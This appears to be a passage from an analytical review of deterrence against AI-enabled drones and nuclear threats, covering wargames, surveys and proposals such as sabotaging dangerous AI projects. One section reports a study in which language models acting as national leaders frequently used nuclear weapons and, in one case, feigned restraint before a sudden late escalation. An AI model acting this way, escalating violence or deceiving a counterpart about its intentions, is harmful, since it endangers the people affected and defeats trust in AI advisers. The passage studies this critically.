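History supports Rehman on truck-mounted missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft made about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers and related targets. Crews reported destroying around 80 launchers, but a later US Air Force study could not confirm any. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but Iran was still firing missiles after more than five weeks of American and Israeli bombing in 2026. Bombers on open airfields are much easier to find, as Ukraine showed in Operation Spider's Web.

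Rehman's case rests on analogies with earlier contests between hiders and finders, in which people did the inventing on both sides. If the finder had much better AI than the hider, the hider might not be able to catch up. Amodei makes this point about defence in general, and thinks only a country with comparably powerful AI could keep pace. The air war over Ukraine can't settle whether he is right, because the two sides have had roughly equal technology and each has recovered from the other's surprises within months.

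### Warning satellites, operators and missile shields

Blinding early-warning satellites would hurt some countries more than others. A government that plans to launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive needs a few minutes' warning, whereas one that relies on submarines can retaliate days after a surprise attack. The greater danger may be that officers who suddenly lose their satellites could mistake the loss for the start of a war.

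An attacker could also mislead the people in charge of the weapons. Rehman warns of convincing fakes of key individuals in a country's chain of command. A state can reduce this risk by depending less on people. Russia has reportedly kept a partly automatic Soviet system, Perimeter, which is meant to pass on the authority to launch if an attack cuts off the leadership. In 2022 North Korea stated that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Automation raises the chance of retaliation, *r* in the condition for deterrence, because a launch no longer depends on somebody being willing to order it. It also removes officers who might doubt a false alarm, as Petrov did in 1983.

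A country could also escape punishment by shooting down the retaliating missiles, but recent evidence favours nuclear deterrence. From September to November 2026 Ukraine, which was very short of Patriots, stopped only 26 Russian ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8 per cent (NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026)). The Emirates had plenty of Patriots at the start of their war and reported destroying 152 of 165 ballistic missiles in two days, while the other 13 fell into the sea. But those Iranian missiles were shorter-range and carried conventional explosives. A defence that stopped 92 per cent of 500 nuclear warheads would still let 40 through.

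### An attack with no clear moment to answer

Even a nuclear force that nobody can destroy deters only attacks that its owner would plausibly answer with nuclear weapons. Amodei suggests that one country might take over another using only AI surveillance and propaganda, and that there might never be a moment when everyone could see what was happening and agree that a nuclear response was justified. This is a larger version of the problem posed by a hundred small attacks.

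He adds that an attacker using drones might bet that the defender's nuclear threat is a bluff. A swarm could threaten a country with conquest and still seem less terrible than a nuclear strike, and he isn't sure that a democracy would use nuclear weapons to stop it. Goldstein and Salib are more confident, at least about an invasion of the United States itself.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a nuclear strike would do the attacker 1,000 units of harm. If conquering a country would bring it 500 units of gain, the attacker will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of a nuclear response is above 50 per cent. Fear of retaliation against its own cities might well make a defender less likely than that to respond, especially if the drones take one province at a time and kill few civilians. Amodei's doubt therefore seems reasonable even without a breakthrough in finding submarines,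 as long as the drones are good enough to win.

### Deterring the AI project before the weapon exists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose acting earlier. They distinguish two kinds of advantage that AI could bring. The first, which includes next-generation drones, would let a country defeat its rivals in conventional war but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. The second would end nuclear deterrence, for example by revealing every submarine and mobile launcher or by providing a reliable missile shield.

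They propose that the great powers deter one another from seeking such dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seems to be heading for it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. The sabotage might begin with spying and covert interference, move to open cyberattacks on data centres, and end with physical strikes on them. They believe this situation already exists by default, since data centres are hard to protect. They want governments to make it safer by stating clearly what would provoke each step, allowing inspections and building data centres far from cities.

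If it worked, the threat of sabotage would protect the submarines by preventing anyone from building AI that could find them. It would do much less about drones, because Russia and Ukraine are improving theirs month by month without superintelligence, and there is no single project to sabotage. The threat also works only if governments notice a dangerous project in time. Rehman doubts that they would, because an AI breakthrough leaves nothing like the radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet bomb. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that a belief in decisive AI weapons gives countries a reason to start a preventive war. They also question whether the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else, and they prefer cooperation, perhaps alongside carefully designed deterrence.

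Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about drone accidents. Large numbers of autonomous drones might stray over a disputed border or misread a signal, and a small error could lead to a "flash war" before anyone could intervene. They recommend crisis hotlines between governments and explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, though not necessarily for every minor engagement.

They consider terrorists and small rogue states too unpredictable to deter. They would instead keep dangerous AI from them, chiefly by tracking the advanced chips used in data centres as governments track enriched uranium. That could slow down a group that wanted AI to help it design a germ, but it would not stop one that wanted self-guiding drones, since the computers in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars each.

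## Wargames, surveys and simulated crises

Researchers can invent a crisis, give it to two groups of people and change one detail for one group. Any difference in what the groups decide then comes from that detail or from chance. Real conflicts don't allow this comparison, since nobody can rerun the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 without drones to see whether it would have stopped sooner. Researchers can also record attacks that players considered and rejected, which a list of real raids leaves out. But nobody in an invented crisis can die or lose an election, so players may take risks they would avoid in office.

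### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether having people on board explains such differences. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as an American planning staff with 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same crisis. Katunia, a fictional state in a territorial dispute with an American ally, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed plane whose four occupants had died.

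All three teams that lost a crewed plane recommended a military strike, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a strike. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one army officer said. The drone teams preferred measures such as a diplomatic protest, a threat of sanctions, a show of force or fighter escorts for later flights.

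Seven teams is a very small sample. If three teams would have chosen to strike regardless of which aircraft they lost, the chance that they happened to be the three that lost the crewed plane is 1 in 35, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had survived.

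All the players were Americans with military backgrounds, and elected leaders might worry more about public opinion than they did. Katunia was scripted, so it could not respond. The teams dealt with only a single loss, and Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke a stronger reaction, especially from a state with few drones.

The game's main limitation for the argument about mass killing is that the drone was the target of the attack. The game suggests that a government will tolerate losing a machine, but not that it will tolerate a machine killing its people. The United States retaliated after the drone attack that killed its soldiers at Tower 22.

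### Milder crises, but more of them

If drone losses provoke less retaliation, drones should make crises less likely to escalate, but they also make crises easier to start. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), warned that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because governments see less risk in sending them. Lin-Greenberg cites studies in which American presidents, officials and voters supported sending drones more readily than crewed aircraft. The survey experiments in Walsh's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* found important but "nuanced" effects on American opinion. In an earlier version of the wargame paper, Lin-Greenberg expected drones to make the use of force more frequent but less likely to escalate.

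Which effect matters more depends on how much more often governments use force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sends crewed aircraft across a disputed border ten times a year, and each flight has a 4 per cent chance of starting a war. The yearly chance of war is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34 per cent. If each drone flight has only a 1 per cent chance of starting a war, ten flights a year lower the risk to about 10 per cent, but forty raise it back to about 33 per cent. In this example, drones make war less likely only if the government sends them less than about four times as often as it would have sent crewed aircraft.

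Every team in Lin-Greenberg's game started with an aircraft already lost, so the game can't show how much more often governments would send drones or how much more often the other side would shoot. In a further wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that people were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. This helps a country under attack, which can defend itself with little fear of retaliation. But the sender has little reason to stop, since losing drones costs little and doesn't start a wider conflict. This is the stability-instability paradox applied to machines. The nightly interceptions over the Strait of Hormuz briefly followed this pattern after the June 2026 deal, until the two sides resumed fighting.

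### Can a cheap threat be believed?

Strategists have long held that a threat is believable if making it requires a sacrifice. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows that it will fight, because it can no longer retreat. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014) that such a sacrifice shows a government is willing to start a war, but not that it will keep fighting, since voters tire of a war that kills their soldiers. A government with drones can instead threaten to attack "all day long, with no risk to me", and its enemy has good reason to believe it.

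Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers studying at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017, according to Stanford. She concluded that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed, and that countries can show resolve with drones, which make a long campaign easier to sustain. She also drew on criminology, where certainty of punishment often deters better than severity. Traffic-light cameras, for example, have reduced violations more than extra police patrols and higher fines, even where the camera fines were lower.

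In the condition for deterrence set out earlier, Zegart's drones have a small *C* but a large *r*, and they can strike repeatedly. Suppose a government threatens an invasion that would do 100 units of harm, and its enemy thinks the invasion is 10 per cent likely. The expected punishment is 10 units. If the government instead threatens weekly drone strikes that would each do 1 unit of harm and are each 90 per cent likely, the expected punishment is 0.9 units a week. The drone threat is then greater if the enemy expects the campaign to last at least 12 weeks.

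The survey measured officers' opinions, not what their governments would do under attack. It asked about next-generation drones able to fly and fight like jet fighters. According to Stanford, Zegart was not examining quadcopters or the existing Predators and Reapers, so her results don't directly apply to the cheap drones that have done most of the killing since 2022. Her best case for drone threats was a state with armed drones threatening a state without them, and fewer states now lack them. Four in five of the officers thought that 50 states or fewer would have armed drones within a decade. By early 2025 Drone Wars UK had already counted 48 states with large armed drones.

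The war in Ukraine is a hard test of Zegart's argument. Russia has shown that it can send drones all day, for years, and Ukraine has not given in. Part of the reason is that Russia wants Ukraine to surrender something, and threats are less likely to achieve that than to persuade an enemy to leave things as they are. A government loses less face by not attacking than by giving up territory, which everyone can see. The argument may therefore work better for deterrence than for conquest. A state that wanted to discourage small drone attacks could answer each one with a small strike of its own. Israel and Iran tried something like this in April 2024, and deterrence held for less than six months.

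Her argument also conflicts with the use of American soldiers in West Berlin as a "plate-glass window" that an invader would have to shatter. If the United States had stationed drones there instead, an invader could have destroyed them and expected the reaction that Lin-Greenberg's drone teams recommended. Drones may be good for sustaining a punishment, but they are poor at convincing an enemy that the punishment will come.

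### Autonomous weapons on both sides

RAND, an American research organisation that did much of the Cold War's thinking on nuclear strategy, examined the same problem with a wargame set in East Asia, in which the United States, China and their neighbours all made wide use of AI and autonomous weapons. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) report in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* that crewed forces may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, which fits the point about Berlin.

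The players could also choose how much autonomy to give their weapons, and they used more autonomy to show the other side that they were determined. But the weapons then reacted before people could think, and this speed led to escalation that nobody had intended. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of such "flash wars" as common, and Hendrycks and colleagues share it.

Wong and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of relationships involved. In the Cold War, people had to understand other people. With autonomous weapons, people must also predict the enemy's machines, and machines must interpret both people and each other. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at recognising signals, particularly that the other side wants to de-escalate. A weapon that missed such a signal and kept firing could wreck a ceasefire like the one between India and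 Pakistan.

A single game shows that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is. The players acted as they imagined people with future weapons would, and nobody yet has much real experience with such weapons. Wong and colleagues recommended more games with other scenarios and a study of past accidents in which automated weapons hit friendly forces or civilians.

### A threat that carries itself out

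The RAND players gave up some control to look determined. Dr Strangelove, the scientist in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film, explains the extreme version of this tactic, a doomsday machine that fires automatically and that nobody can switch off. Thomas Schelling had compared such tactics to a game of chicken in which two cars race towards each other and one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, so the other has to swerve.

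Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. All three of their experiments in Britain described a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, in which President Putin warns the alliance not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. All participants first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then one in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In some versions of the threat Putin keeps control of the decision, and in others a computer launches automatically when Russia's warning systems detect a NATO attack.

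Explicit threats worked better than vague ones. In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The effect of automation was less consistent.

| Effect of automation, compared with a threat that Putin controls | 800 of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
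|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems likelier to use nuclear weapons | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No real difference |
| People are less willing to defy the threat | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| An accidental launch seems likelier | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No real difference |

The wording of the first experiment may have exaggerated the effect, because it explicitly said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line from the two later experiments. The members of Parliament are the most useful group because they might have to vote on such a war. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent under either kind of explicit threat, but they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and that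 backing down from an unprecedented machine might be easier to justify to voters.

Even the stronger results come from people who read a few paragraphs and answered questions. They did not have to face Estonia's government, and Russia did not have to convince them that the machine was switched on, because the scenario said that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. In a real crisis, the threatening government would struggle to prove this and would have a strong incentive to keep a hidden off switch.

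The experiments don't involve drones, and Schwartz and Horowitz leave open whether automation would also make conventional threats more believable. The results still weaken the case for relying on nuclear weapons to prevent conquest by drones. In the experiments, as in Ukraine, the nuclear threat protects the invader, and it could protect an invading army of drones in the same way. But an explicit threat also worked against Russia by making the public more afraid of it and more willing to raise military spending and keep Britain's nuclear weapons.

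### Language models as heads of state

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London replaced human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

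Nuclear threats mostly failed. The opponent stepped down after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, from alerts upwards, and after 18 per cent of those that involved using a battlefield nuclear weapon or something worse. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly, so stepping down only ever meant using less violence.

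All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, which became all-out war under a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally making actions more violent than intended. When games had no deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every one against the other models. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight, some of them by a sudden nuclear escalation just before time ran out. Because it had been cautious earlier, its opponents had come to treat it as safe to push.

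These results are useful evidence about the models, and their main lesson is that restraint in one kind of test is not enough reason to trust an AI adviser. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models decide on nuclear war, but armed forces already use AI for analysis and decision support. The results may also be out of date, because newer versions have since replaced these models, as Payne expected.

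The 25 per cent figure is very weak evidence about human leaders. The rules gave territory to whichever side chose the more violent action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model therefore lost territory if it stepped down and its rival did not, and it faced no pressure to step down from voters, generals or the destruction of cities. The 268 actions also come from only 21 games, so many of them are successive moves in the same game and not separate tests. Without knowing how often the models stepped down after non-nuclear actions, we cannot tell whether the nuclear threats made any difference.

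People seem to behave differently. Schwartz and Horowitz describe an earlier wargame in which officers, officials and academics from around the world could hack an enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. That is alarming but far below 95 per cent. The two games differ too much for an exact comparison, however. Payne also cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

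Payne offers two explanations for the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons. They may lack the fear that held back Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or the taboo on nuclear use may be weaker than it looks because it has never been put under enough pressure. The second explanation can't be dismissed, since 81 years without nuclear use are compatible with a worrying level of risk. But a game between language models is poor evidence for it, because the rules, the training and the wording of the instructions could all explain the same behaviour. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own game between AI-controlled nuclear powers, answer "We Don't Know" to the question in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

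### The attackers that nobody has simulated

| Study | Who took part | Who attacks or threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg | 28 people with military experience, then 158 officers | A fictional state that shoots down an aircraft |
| Zegart | 259 foreign officers | States with advanced armed drones |
| Wong and colleagues | Players in one wargame | States with autonomous weapons |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | About 1,860 members of the public and 117 members of Parliament | A nuclear-armed state invading a neighbour |
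| Payne | Three language models | Two nuclear-armed states |

All of these studies are about governments. Groups acting for a state appear only in the background of Lin-Greenberg's story, where Katunia backs forces that attack its neighbour, and none of the studies includes independent groups or individuals as attackers. CNAS ran a wargame on how various actors might use drones, but it was meant to generate ideas about tactics and likely responses, not to test whether a threat would stop anyone. *Is Technology the Answer?* (Walsh 2018) considers armed groups as the target of coercion. Drones ought to help a government coerce insurgents, since they can watch for hours and strike precisely, but Walsh emphasises the limits of what they have achieved.

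Researchers have presumably avoided independent attackers because they can't recruit would-be mass murderers as players. They can recruit officers and politicians to play their own roles, but an officer who pretends to be a mass murderer will probably reason like an officer. Zegart adds that independent groups have obscure leaders and membership, and may want things that don't involve costs and benefits "in this world". A game with sensible players would leave out what makes these attackers hard to deter.

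None of the five studies tests how people would respond to a massacre of civilians by drone. Payne's games come closest. In them, Gemini threatened to destroy the enemy's cities, while GPT-5.2's written plans limited its strikes to military targets. Researchers could fill this gap by using Lin-Greenberg's method and telling some teams that a drone swarm had killed a hundred people in a market, others that a crewed bomber had done it, and others that a hundred separate drones had each killed one person over a year. Comparing the teams' responses would show whether people punish a hundred small attacks less than one large one, as the worked examples in this subject, including the ones above, assume.
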